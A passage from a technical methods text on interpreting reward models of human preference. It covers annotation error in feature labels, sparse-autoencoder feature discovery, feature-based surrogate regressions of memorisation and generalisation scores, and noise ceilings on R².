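Sharma and colleagues' result suggests that a couple of dozen broad features can capture most of what is predictable in such data, though the regression and the reward model may not get the same pairs right even if they are equally accurate. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) offers more direct support. Fifty people looked at pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and picked the reason for each choice from 21 categories. They selected "other" only 8.35% of the time. But they were explaining other people's choices using a ready-made list, so the categories probably cover fewer of the real reasons than this figure suggests.

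A longer list of features is less likely to leave out something important, but its features are more likely to overlap. Sharma and colleagues had separate features for matching the beliefs a user stated and those the user implied. They reported a single combined effect because the estimated weights of these two features were the most strongly correlated of any pair. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model proposed about fifty features that might explain people's choices, and a second pass merged them into twelve.

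Verhoeven and colleagues keep the overlapping features and add up their contributions within each block. This works when the overlapping features are in the same block, as type-token ratio and length are in the complexity block. Their PRISM reward models did better when the chosen response had the less varied vocabulary, which they attribute to rejected responses full of random text. Length seems a simpler explanation, because longer texts repeat more words and so usually have a lower ratio. The block total is the same however the contributions are divided between the two features. Adding up doesn't help when the overlap crosses blocks, for instance if fuller compliance usually takes more words.

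### Features as an input to the reward model

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, put named features to a different use. They fed four of them to the reward model itself: length, a toxicity score, a refusal indicator and the similarity of the response to the prompt. The score becomes

r(x, y) = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h ⊙ f)

where h is the hidden representation of the text, f holds the four features, and the last term lets a feature count for more in some contexts than in others. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the AUC of the best of ten models rose from 0.74 to 0.84.

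Added one at a time, length raised the AUC by 0.03, toxicity by 0.06, refusal by 0.02 and similarity by 0.05. Oprea and Bâra attribute the joint gain of 0.10 to interactions between features that are weak individually. But the separate gains add up to 0.16, more than the joint gain, which suggests that the features largely overlap.

This design is more useful for building a better reward model than for explaining one. The weight on length in φ is easy to read, but h also carries information about length, so that weight is only part of length's effect on the reward. The augmented model is also a new reward model, so its weights do not explain the original.

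### How annotation fails

An annotator that is fairly reliable on single responses can be poor at differences. Suppose that a feature's true value has variance v across responses, that the annotator adds independent error with variance e, and that the true values of two responses to the same prompt have correlation ρ. The share of variance that is real is v / (v + e) for a single response. For the difference it is

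v(1 − ρ) / (v(1 − ρ) + e)

because subtraction removes what the two responses have in common but none of the error. If e is a quarter of v, single labels are 80% signal. With ρ = 0.7, the differences are only 55% signal. The problem is probably worse in COMMUNITY, where one model wrote all the responses and they are more alike. A feature that seems to matter less there than in PRISM may just be harder to measure.

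Random error of this kind weakens a feature's apparent effect on both seen and unseen pairs, since the same labels go into both analyses. Systematic error is more dangerous, because it can make a feature appear to have an effect that is due to something else. It can arise when a classifier is used outside its domain. The dialogue-act scheme comes from spoken conversations between people and machines, and the emotion labels come from Reddit comments. Verhoeven and colleagues concede that the classifiers will be less accurate on chatbot responses, but argue that this does little harm because they only need a classifier to give a higher logit when there is a sign of anger, not to identify anger as the dominant emotion. That argument is reasonable if the logits are only shifted or compressed, but it fails if they vary with some other difference between responses, such as length.

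An implausible rate is often the first sign of a faulty annotator. Oprea and Bâra's indicator flagged about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses as refusals, and they concluded that refusal has little bearing on preference. That rate is implausibly high, so the indicator was probably detecting something else. In this dataset, the chosen and rejected texts each repeat the whole earlier conversation. If the indicator was applied to the full texts, that would explain why the two rates agree, but not why they are so high.

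Labels can also be checked against each other. If every response had exactly one of the three compliance labels (full, partial or non-compliance), two responses that differed in full compliance would also differ in one of the other two. In PRISM, 35.2% of pairs differ in full compliance, but only 23.2% differ in partial compliance and 1.7% in non-compliance. So in at least 10% of pairs, at least one response doesn't have exactly one label. Some responses, such as greetings or empty replies, may fit none of the labels, but part of the discrepancy could well be error. In COMMUNITY, the same calculation gives only about 0.3%.

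Rare features are especially vulnerable to annotation errors. If the annotator wrongly flagged one complying response in 200 as a refusal, about 1% of PRISM pairs would show a false difference, and these would make up 60% of all the refusal differences the annotator found. In COMMUNITY, the two responses differ in non-compliance in about 14 of 137,000 pairs (0.01%). Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that such features are too rare in this dataset for reliable Shapley values. COMMUNITY therefore provides almost no evidence about how reward models treat refusals.

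A language-model annotator may also share the reward model's biases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users preferred the response that drew on their personal information in 45% of the clear-cut comparisons, while a GPT-5.2 judge preferred it in 67% and a widely used open reward model in 81%. If that judge had labelled responses as "well tailored to the user", the label would have predicted the reward model's scores well, partly because both overvalue the same thing. These biases vary between language models. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured fulfilling a sensitive request over refusing it by about four percentage points less than people did, while other language models were closer to people. Both results concern preferences rather than labels, but an annotator's preferences could still affect its answers to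 questions about judgement or validation.

An accurate label may still miss the concept the analyst cares about. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded how much responses agreed with the user in three preference datasets, including Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were slightly more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A plain "validation" feature therefore mixes flattery with warranted agreement.

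### Checking the labels

The basic check is to have people label a sample and compare. Raw agreement is misleading for rare features, because an annotator that never reports a refusal agrees with people 98% of the time if 2% of responses refuse. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.98, so κ is 0. A random sample is also inefficient, because only about five of 300 PRISM pairs would differ in non-compliance, and probably none of 300 COMMUNITY pairs would. It is better to sample flagged and unflagged responses separately. It also helps to have two people label each response, since an annotator can't be expected to agree with people more than those people agree with each other.

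A second annotator, preferably a language model from a different developer, can relabel the whole dataset. Comparing the final attributions under the two sets of labels is more useful than measuring how often the labels agree, because annotators can disagree on many responses without changing the conclusion. Two further checks need no human labels. Correlating each feature difference with the length difference would reveal, for example, an emotion score that mostly tracks length. Adding a disclaimer to a few hundred responses would show whether the disclaimer label changes while the others stay the same.

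Verhoeven and colleagues rely mainly on the record of their tools in earlier work, and point out that the three blocks that matter most to their analysis (user margin, model identity and user traits) come from the datasets and need no automatic annotation. This protects their main results from annotation error. But annotation error makes a feature look less important than it is, so blocks with exact values have an advantage over blocks that depend on a classifier. The low importance of emotion or sycophancy may partly reflect how poorly the labels measure them.

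## Discovering features without a prior list

None of the 84 response features that Verhoeven and colleagues used records whether a response contains bullet points. Yet in Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that the choice between lists and paragraphs affected people's preferences more than any other feature they identified. With length held constant, a response's predicted chance of winning was 48 percentage points lower if it was in prose and the other had a list than if the reverse was true.

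*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) introduces WIMHF, a method that finds recurring differences between responses without starting from a list of features. It mainly uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a vector as a few active components, each of which people can often describe in words.

### Training the autoencoder on response differences

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. WIMHF uses an OpenAI model that gives each response an embedding of 1,536 numbers. For two responses A and B, in random order, it takes the difference e = e(A) − e(B). The individual numbers in e have no readable meaning, so the autoencoder translates them into components and back:

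z = S(We), ê = Dz

W turns the 1,536 numbers into 32 component values. In a batch of B pairs, S keeps the 4B values furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. D then turns each pair's values into an approximation ê of the original difference e. The average pair therefore has four active components, but a pair with many differences can have more. Because the autoencoder has to rebuild e from so few values, it does best when each component represents a difference that recurs across many pairs.

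For the spider pair, with "Eight." as response A, z might be −2.1 on a component for elaboration, +0.8 on one for direct answers, and zero on most of the others. A negative value means response B has more of the feature. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values, and Movva and colleagues found that these learned many concepts twice, once for each response.

Training minimises

L = ‖e − ê₈‖² + ‖e − ê₃₂‖²

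where ê₈ uses only the first eight components and ê₃₂ uses all of them. The first term pushes broad differences into the first eight components and leaves finer ones to the rest.

Autoencoders used to study the inner workings of language models often have tens of thousands of components. Movva and colleagues tried up to 128 and found that the extra components did not improve predictions of human choices and were more often redundant. They still consider the number of components a judgement call, because on Community Alignment 128 components gave 72 distinct features, while 32 gave only 24.

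### Naming the components and testing the names

A component starts as an unnamed column of numbers. To name it, WIMHF gives GPT-5 five pairs from the top 5% of the component's values and asks for the concept that most clearly separates the two responses. It repeats this with different pairs to get five candidate names. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs on which the component is active and marks which response fits each name better (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither). The correlation between these marks and the component's values is the name's fidelity. WIMHF keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity, but drops the component if that correlation is not statistically significant.

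The significance test includes a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 32 components the threshold is about 0.0016, so names should rarely pass by chance. The correction does not count the five candidates per component, which makes the test somewhat more lenient than it looks. With 300 pairs, a name can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only 3% of the variance in its component. Passing therefore shows that a name is related to its component, but the name may still miss most of what activates the component. Movva and colleagues treat the names as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of values.

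On average, 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 components passed, but only 4.9 of 32 did with principal components, a standard way to summarise vectors.

### How much of human preference the components capture

The last step of WIMHF relates each component to the human choices:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βzⱼ + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures how strongly component j is associated with preference beyond what length explains. Movva and colleagues also predicted choices from all the components together, and compared these predictions with those of a reward model they fine-tuned from Llama-3.2 3B. The table gives the AUC of each, where 0.5 is chance.

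| Dataset | Reward model | Components | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

Two thirds of the gain is a lot for four active components per pair, but the share varies widely between datasets. Most of the shortfall is already present in the embeddings, before the autoencoder is applied. A regression on the full embedding differences has an average AUC of about 0.70, and the components retain 84% of its gain over chance. On PRISM the two are almost equal (0.671 for the components and 0.674 for the embeddings). The embeddings miss part of what the reward model uses, such as how well a response fits its prompt, because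 WIMHF embeds the response alone. Adding interactions between prompt and response raised the AUC of the embeddings on Anthropic's data from 0.647 to 0.674.

Embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers. If the two responses in the Berlin pair had been "1989" and "1987", WIMHF would probably have found no useful difference between them.

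Some Community Alignment participants explained their choices in writing, which allowed a separate check. A language model judged whether any of a pair's four active components matched the person's explanation, and found a match for 60.4% of 5,000 pairs. When given four random inactive components instead, it found a match 33.3% of the time. The difference is large, but the high rate for random components suggests that many component names are broad or that the judge accepted loose matches. The judge also ignored direction, so "emphasises sustainability" would match an explanation whether the person praised sustainability or complained about it.

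All of these results concern human choices. A component with a large β predicts which response people preferred, but does not show where a reward model goes wrong. In Community Alignment, for example, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 points. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that people objected to irrelevance. One person asked for outfits for a formal event and was told to rent or buy second-hand for environmental reasons. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might learn that sustainability is bad in general, and then rank responses wrongly when a prompt is about the environment. But β would be the same whether or not a reward model had made this mistake.

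### Linking components to regions of the memorisation map

Verhoeven and colleagues changed what the autoencoder had to learn in order to connect discovered features with reward-model behaviour. They divided each memorisation map into four triangular regions, named here by training score and then held-out score: low/low, medium/medium, high/low and high/high. Of the earlier examples, A would fall into high/low, the region of high CM, B into high/high and C into low/low.

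They then trained an autoencoder on the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It had 32 components, about four of them active per pair. A positive value for a component means the chosen response has more of that feature. They took the embeddings from Llama-3.2-1B, the language model their reward models start from, so that the components would draw on information the reward models could use.

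A classifier also had to predict each pair's region from its active components. For region r it computes

sᵣ = bᵣ + Σ wᵣⱼzⱼ

and turns the four values of s into probabilities. The training loss gives equal weight to rebuilding the embedding difference and to predicting the region. A positive wᵣⱼ means that a pair is more likely to be in region r when the chosen response has more of feature j, other components being equal. These weights are associations, and they don't show how accurately the classifier predicts the regions. The classifier also shapes the components during training, so the autoencoder favours features that separate the regions over those that best describe the responses.

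In PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues found long, neutral, fully compliant chosen responses in the high/high region and brief ones, sometimes a single word, in the high/low region. This fits the idea that the reward models apply "longer is better" to unseen pairs and have to memorise the exceptions. The medium/medium region contained responses that took sides on charged political topics, where the preferred response may depend on the user's position. A component for detailed factual background on a conflict had a weight of +0.64 there.

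The individual weights support the finding about brevity less consistently. Fidelity in this table is again the correlation between a component and its name.

| The response … | Fidelity | Low/low | Medium/medium | High/low | High/high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is a one-word affirmation | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| is a terse one-word reply | 0.71 | −0.08 | −0.00 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| is brief, without elaboration | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0.50 | −0.46 |
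| gives a direct explanation or definition | 0.35 | 0.01 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.18 |

The third component accounts for most of the contrast between the high/low and high/high regions, but it is negative in almost every pair. Taken literally, that would mean the rejected response is almost always the briefer one, which is implausible, so the sign cannot have its usual meaning. The contrast must come from how far below zero the value is. The direction still agrees with Verhoeven and colleagues' reading, but the evidence is less direct than the weight of 0.50 suggests. The component for background on a conflict has a different weakness. Its fidelity is only 0.22, so its name accounts for about 5% of its variance.

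The regions were harder to tell apart in COMMUNITY. Formatting appeared in all of them, most of all in low/low, and topic separated the medium/medium and high/low regions from the other two. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the differences are subtler because one model wrote all the responses. They call their overall conclusions from the autoencoders tentative.

### Near-duplicates and the difficulty of replication

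Verhoeven and colleagues first tried to reproduce WIMHF's features, but found this difficult with every embedding model and setting they used. Many components were strongly correlated and received nearly identical names. Training a separate autoencoder for each region made the problem worse, so they added the classifier to a single autoencoder.

Some duplication remained, as the six COMMUNITY components with the highest fidelity all describe lists or prose. Four of these and a component for formal tone, which is active in every pair, take up nearly three of the four active places in an average pair. Most of the other components are active in only a few per cent of pairs.

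Movva and colleagues, by contrast, report that 18.0 of their 19.6 validated features per dataset were distinct, and that a different random seed or embedding model gave similar features. But they tested the effect of changing the seed or embedding model only on Anthropic's data, by matching each feature to the one with the most similar name in the other run. This method finds a match even for a feature that has no real counterpart, and they give five matched pairs per test as examples but no overall score. The test therefore does not rule out the problem that Verhoeven and colleagues had.

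Some components may be active in every pair because of the order in which the responses are subtracted. Movva and colleagues randomise the order, so the average difference is close to zero. Verhoeven and colleagues always subtract the rejected response from the chosen one, which leaves the average difference in the data, and these components may be capturing it. Training the same autoencoder on differences with random signs, then restoring the original signs, would test this.

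The two sets of names overlap in their themes. For Community Alignment, both sets include prose versus lists, sustainability, technology, luxury, mindfulness and time management. For PRISM, both include terse answers, refusals to give opinions and statements about being an AI. The themes seem more reproducible than the individual components, so a conclusion about "brevity" is safer than one about a particular component and its weight.

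### Choosing between discovered and named features

Discovery is most useful for finding features an analyst would overlook. An analyst might well list formatting, but probably not unwanted advice about sustainability. A language model can also generate features directly from preference pairs. Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with one such method, Inverse Constitutional AI, taking ten features from each on five datasets. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted human choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The language model tended to produce broad principles, such as answering with specifics, and missed narrower patterns like the sustainability advice.

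A named feature such as "number of tokens" has the same definition in PRISM, in COMMUNITY and in every run, whereas each autoencoder learns its own components. Discovery also tends to miss rare differences, because a feature that separates very few pairs does little to reduce the reconstruction error. It works only on the text, so it cannot find the user margin or the user's education.

The two approaches work best in sequence. An analyst can discover features, discard duplicates, clearly define the rest, and have an annotator label every pair. Movva and colleagues used a similar process to compare datasets, choosing twelve general features and having a language model label 10,000 pairs per dataset. The analyst can then add the new labels to the surrogate alongside the named features. The new labels need the same checks as any others.

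### Autoencoders inside the reward model

The autoencoders so far describe the responses, and only the region classifier connects them to the reward models. A third option is to read the reward model's own hidden representation. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built an autoencoder into the reward model itself, a design they call SARM. They first trained it on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They then discarded the later layers, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the earlier layers and a linear head on 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is

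r(x, y) = Σ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the activation of component i for the whole text and wᵢ is its weight. Each component's contribution is exactly wᵢzᵢ, so no surrogate is needed to divide up the score.

Accuracy did not drop, and the largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 72.5 for the best reward model in the comparison. Its score fell to 68.4 when Zhang, Shi and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size. Changing the weight of one safety-related component raised the scores of safe responses to safety prompts and left the other scores largely unchanged.

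The names are still approximate. GPT-4o named one component "ethical considerations", but one of the texts that activated it was a routine offer to answer further questions. And SARM explains only reward models built this way. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also built a new reward model, a small network on top of 256 autoencoder directions from an unchanged language model.

Other researchers have applied autoencoders to conventional reward models. *SAFER* (2025) used one to find safety-related features and to choose which preference data to alter. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) identified components that respond to style by comparing paired responses, then suppressed them during scoring, without retraining the reward model. These methods reflect the reward model's own computation more closely than a description of the responses can. But a component's activation in a single reward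 model doesn't show whether training on a particular pair caused it.

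## Fitting the surrogate and checking its fit

Attributions divide a surrogate's prediction among response features, so their meaning depends on what the surrogate predicts. The analyst should decide what it will predict before choosing between a linear model and a network.

### Choosing the target

| Target | One value per | What a feature's weight describes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | response | how much score the feature earns |
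| Reward gap | pair | how far a difference in the feature moves the gap |
| Training score (TM) | pair | whether the feature makes seen pairs easier or harder to rank |
| Held-out score (TG) | pair | the same for unseen pairs |
| Counterfactual memorisation (CM) | pair | where training on the pair makes the most difference |

The raw reward is the simplest target because it needs only one reward model and one response, but it has no natural unit. Christian found striking differences in scale and range between the scores of ten open reward models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) regressed reward on text features in three training environments, where the standard deviation of the reward was 0.84, 0.91 and 2.73. A weight of one point would have meant something different in each environment, so the study standardised both the features and the reward.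 The quality of the fit can still vary widely after standardising. One feature, a judge's score called HEX, explained 65% of the variance in reward in one environment and 5% in another.

The reward gap removes everything the two responses share, including the effect of the prompt. Converting the gap into a probability p compresses large gaps. Widening a gap from 3 to 5 raises p only from 0.95 to 0.99, while moving it from −1 to 1 raises p from 0.27 to 0.73. A surrogate fitted to the gap gives these two changes equal weight, while one fitted to the probability gives the first very little.

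The scale of the surrogate's target affects what counts as memorisation. Pairs B and C on the invented memorisation map had the same CM, although training widened B's gap far more. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their targets, TM, TG and CM, as based on probabilities, but the Shapley values they report look too large for that. On COMMUNITY, the values for user margin have an average size of 0.83 when the target is TM, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 for most pairs. The surrogates therefore probably predicted a stretched version of the scores, such as log-odds. The average effects for CM are also close to those for TM minus those for TG, which suggests that all three targets shared one scale. If so, a feature can be credited with "memorisation" when training merely widened a gap that already had the right sign.

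### A reward that is linear in the features

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features plus a term for the prompt:

r(x, y) = a(x) + Σ βⱼfⱼ(y)

Here fⱼ(y) is the value of feature j in response y, βⱼ is its weight, and a(x) is whatever part of the score depends on the prompt alone. Subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one gives

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = Σ βⱼ[fⱼ(y⁺) − fⱼ(y⁻)] = Σ βⱼdⱼ

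where dⱼ is the feature difference. The term a(x) cancels, so the equation has no intercept, and two responses with identical features have a gap of zero. The user's age cancels as well. The weights are the same in both equations, so the analyst can estimate them from single responses or from pairs.

In the spider pair, the chosen response is 118 tokens shorter than the rejected one and complies fully, while the rejected one does not comply fully. With invented weights of 0.02 per token and 0.4 for full compliance, the gap is 0.02 × (−118) + 0.4 × 1 = −1.96, and p is 0.12.

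An intercept is appropriate when a model sees both options at once and might favour the one shown first. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They showed every option in both positions and fitted

logit(p) = β₀ + Σ βⱼdⱼ

where p is the probability of choosing option A, logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), and dⱼ is A's level minus B's. The intercept β₀ absorbs any preference for a position. This small surrogate predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. The attribute that the language model itself named as most important matched the surrogate's only 61% of the time, so asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for fitting its behaviour.

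A reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot favour a response for coming first. If the analyst randomises the order of the responses in each pair and the intercept still differs clearly from zero, the data probably contain a mistake.

Feature differences lose information when the reward is not linear. If the reward for length follows a curve g, the gap is g(length of y⁺) − g(length of y⁻), which depends on both lengths and not just on their difference. On the flattening curve that Zhao and colleagues found, the gap is large between 60 and 10 tokens but almost zero between 260 and 210, although both pairs differ by 50. A network that receives only the difference cannot distinguish these cases, however flexible it is. Adding the average length of the two responses as an input would solve this, or one function could be fitted to single responses and its predictions subtracted.

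### When the chosen response always comes first

No feature list is complete. Let u be the part of a response's reward that the listed features miss. The gap is then

Σ βⱼdⱼ + (u⁺ − u⁻)

If the two responses in each pair are in random order, the second term averages zero. If the chosen response always comes first, the average is positive for any reward model that has learned something the features do not cover, and the regression needs an intercept to represent it. Without an intercept, the feature weights shift to fit that average. The weight on length, for example, would include the effect of other qualities just because the chosen response is more often the longer one.

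Training raises the intercept further on seen pairs, because it widens gaps regardless of the pair's features. Suppose TG averages 0.60 and TM averages 0.85 on a set of pairs whose two responses have identical features. The intercepts are then about 0.41 and 1.73 in log-odds. The difference of 1.32 is a real effect of training, but it will not be attributed to any feature because it is part of the baseline from which attributions are measured.

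Ordering the pairs this way also makes the surrogate predict whether the reward model agrees with the person, and facts about the person can help with that. Suppose that a reward model favours humour, which is not on the feature list. One group of users prefers the funnier response in 80% of pairs and another group in 50%. The reward model ranks 80% of the first group's pairs correctly and 50% of the second group's, so the surrogate learns that group membership matters, even though the reward model would give the same scores if the groups swapped places. Adding humour to the feature list would remove the effect.

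In COMMUNITY, for example, the user group with the largest drop in TG is people with at most a secondary education, although the reward models never received anyone's level of education. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the models picked up education level through these people's prompts and preferences. That is possible, but the surrogate would give the same result if this group chose differently in ways that the 84 response features don't describe.

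### SEAL, a linear surrogate

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied the linear approach to two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both started from the same 435-million-parameter language model. OpenAssistant trained the earlier one on three datasets of web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the later one on the same three plus hh-rlhf, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data.

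Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts of all 160,800 pairs in hh-rlhf for 19 yes/no features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the qualities that the data should teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were possible confounders. The regression for response t in pair i was

r(t) = αᵢ + Σ βⱼfⱼ(t) + error

The constant αᵢ, known as a fixed effect, differs for each prompt and serves the same purpose as a(x). With two responses per prompt, least squares gives the same weights as a no-intercept regression of the reward gap on the feature differences. So although the target is the raw reward, the method only compares responses to the same prompt.

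| Feature | Weight, earlier model | Weight, later model | p from this feature alone, earlier → later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 | 0.30 → 0.89 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.69 |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to two responses that differ only in the named feature. With other features equal, the earlier model scored harmless responses lower than harmful ones, and the later model scored them higher. Comparing the weights directly is reasonable because the two models' rewards cover similar ranges, from −6.9 to 7.1 and from −8.5 to 6.2. Standard deviations would be a safer way to compare the spread of rewards, since a range depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring texts.

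To limit overlap between features, Revel and colleagues removed every feature whose variance inflation factor was above 5. This factor is 1 / (1 − R²ⱼ), where R²ⱼ is the share of feature j's variance that the other features predict, so they removed features for which this share was above 80%. This keeps the weights stable, but the influence of a removed feature passes to the features that remain. The effective sample is also smaller than 160,800 pairs, because GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness did not distinguish between the two responses in 73% of pairs. The weights for those two features therefore depend mainly on the other 27%.

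A second regression in *SEAL* predicts whether the later model ranked a pair correctly, using an intercept and separate weights for the features of the chosen and the rejected response. If the features affected correctness only through the reward gap, the two weights for each feature would be equal and opposite. Any departure would indicate that a feature makes pairs easier or harder to rank whichever response has it. The main pattern, as expected, was that errors were more common when the rejected response had good qualities, such as eloquence, or the chosen response had bad ones, such as sexually explicit content.

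Comparing the earlier model with the later one is different from comparing unseen pairs with seen ones. Suppose that p for pair B is 0.50 before any training on hh-rlhf, 0.93 after training on all of hh-rlhf except pair B, and 0.98 after training on all of it. Training raises p by 0.48, but CM is only 0.05 because the model learned nearly everything it needed from other pairs. The increased weight for harmlessness could likewise reflect a general rule that works just as well on new pairs. The rise in accuracy on hh-rlhf from 57% to 74% also combines general learning with memorisation.

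An analyst could roughly compare seen and unseen pairs by fitting the same regression separately to pairs from the later model's training data and to a random set of pairs it did not train on. Revel and colleagues tested their weights by rewriting responses.

### Linear models, trees and networks

Verhoeven and colleagues used a neural network with three layers and trained one for each target. On PRISM it had more than 170 inputs, including user traits and user margin. They trained it on 80% of the pairs and measured its fit on the other 20% with

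R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means prediction no better than always guessing the mean. On held-out pairs, R² can also be negative.

| Target | R², PRISM | R², COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| TM | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| TG | 0.52 | 0.38–0.39 |
| CM | 0.39 | 0.33–0.34 |

The ranges reflect small inconsistencies between the paper's text and its tables. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that a relatively small set of features largely explains how well the reward models perform. This conclusion is fair for TM, but much of the fit does not come from the responses, since user margin alone reached an R² of 0.36 on PRISM and 0.47 on COMMUNITY.

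The other R² values for single blocks are harder to interpret. For TM on PRISM they add up to 1.38, more than the 0.56 for all features together. Overlap between blocks could explain that, but not why complexity, which includes length, has an R² of 0.00 for TG on PRISM despite having some of the largest Shapley values. Until someone resolves this, the R² of the full network is the better guide to its fit.

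Networks can represent curves and interactions that linear models miss, and one of Verhoeven and colleagues' findings seems to require a curve. Their reward models tended to rank a pair correctly more often when the two responses differed strongly in emotion, in either direction. The effect of complexity, however, was fairly linear. Verhoeven and colleagues report no linear surrogate for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the R² depends on the network.

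Boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, are a useful middle option. *SeekJudge* (2026) used them to turn seven quality scores into a reward for agents that operate computers. Its 200 trees each have a depth of two, so no tree can combine more than two features. A constraint also keeps the reward from falling when one of the qualities improves. Such constraints make a surrogate easier to read, but they can impose a shape the reward model does not have. For example, a surrogate whose score could never fall as length increased would hide the dip that Zhao and colleagues found in some of their curves.

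Evidence from other fields does not consistently favour one type of surrogate. *ReShap* (2026) imitated game-playing agents with simple surrogates and compared each surrogate's return (its total reward) with the agent's. In one environment, decision trees achieved 98.9% of an agent's return, logistic regression 90.5% and linear regression almost nothing. In another, logistic regression achieved 198.4% of an agent's return and the tree 45.6%. A surrogate that earns nearly twice the agent's return is not a faithful copy, so for attribution it is better to measure how closely the surrogate's predictions match the original's.

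It makes sense to fit a linear model first, then boosted trees and a network on the same split, and to keep the linear model if the others barely improve R². The linear model's weights are already an explanation. If CM is TM minus TG on the scale used, and all three are fitted by least squares with the same pairs and features, the weights for CM are exactly the weights for TM minus those for TG. Training three separate networks does not guarantee this, but the analyst can measure the discrepancy by subtracting the predictions for TG from those for TM and comparing the result with the predictions for CM.

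### How high R² could go

An R² of 0.39 leaves 61% of the variance unexplained, but no surrogate could explain all of it. Each score is an average over a limited number of runs, and part of its variation between pairs is noise. If SD is the standard deviation of the measured scores across pairs and SE is the standard error of one score, a surrogate that predicted every true value perfectly would reach

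maximum R² = 1 − SE² / SD²

With an SD of 0.2 and an SE of 0.1 for CM, the maximum is 1 − 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.75.

Researchers who predict brain activity from images or sounds call this limit the noise ceiling. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, point out that the same stimulus does not produce the same measured response twice. The ceiling lets researchers compare models fitted to data of different quality. For reward models, it lets us compare the three targets, which have different amounts of noise. The next table assumes, for illustration, that all three targets have a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs and that p varies from run to run with the same standard deviation.

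| Target | SE² | Maximum R² | Share of the maximum reached, PRISM | Share reached, COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TM (20 runs) | 0.002 | 0.95 | 59% | 66% |
| TG (5 runs) | 0.008 | 0.80 | 65% | 48% |
| CM | 0.010 | 0.75 | 52% | 44% |

On these assumptions, the surrogate for PRISM explains TG at least as well as TM, even though R² is lower for TG. On COMMUNITY, noise accounts for only a small part of the difference between the two. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If p varied from run to run by 0.3, the maximum R² for CM would be 0.44, and 0.39 would be close to it.

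Verhoeven and colleagues give two reasons for the low R² of CM. A feature that matters equally for seen and unseen pairs cannot help predict the difference between them, and having only five unseen runs makes the scores noisy. These problems compound each other because subtracting TG from TM removes their shared variation but adds their errors.

Estimating the ceiling takes no further training. One way is to calculate SE² for each pair from how much p varies between runs, average it over all pairs, and put that average into the formula. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues also describe a split-half method, which here would mean dividing each pair's runs into two halves, computing CM from each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. If the correlation is ρ, the ceiling is 2ρ / (1 + ρ), so a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.75. Five unseen runs do not divide evenly, and using two in each half would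 make the estimate slightly too low.

If the surrogate's R² is low but already close to the ceiling, adding features will not help, and only more runs of the reward model will. If it is far below the ceiling, the feature list is probably missing something or the surrogate is too simple.

### Two meanings of "held out"

The procedure holds out pairs from some of the reward models to measure TG, and later holds out pairs from the surrogate to check its fit. The Berlin pair can be held out from a reward model even if the surrogate was fitted to that pair's features and TG.

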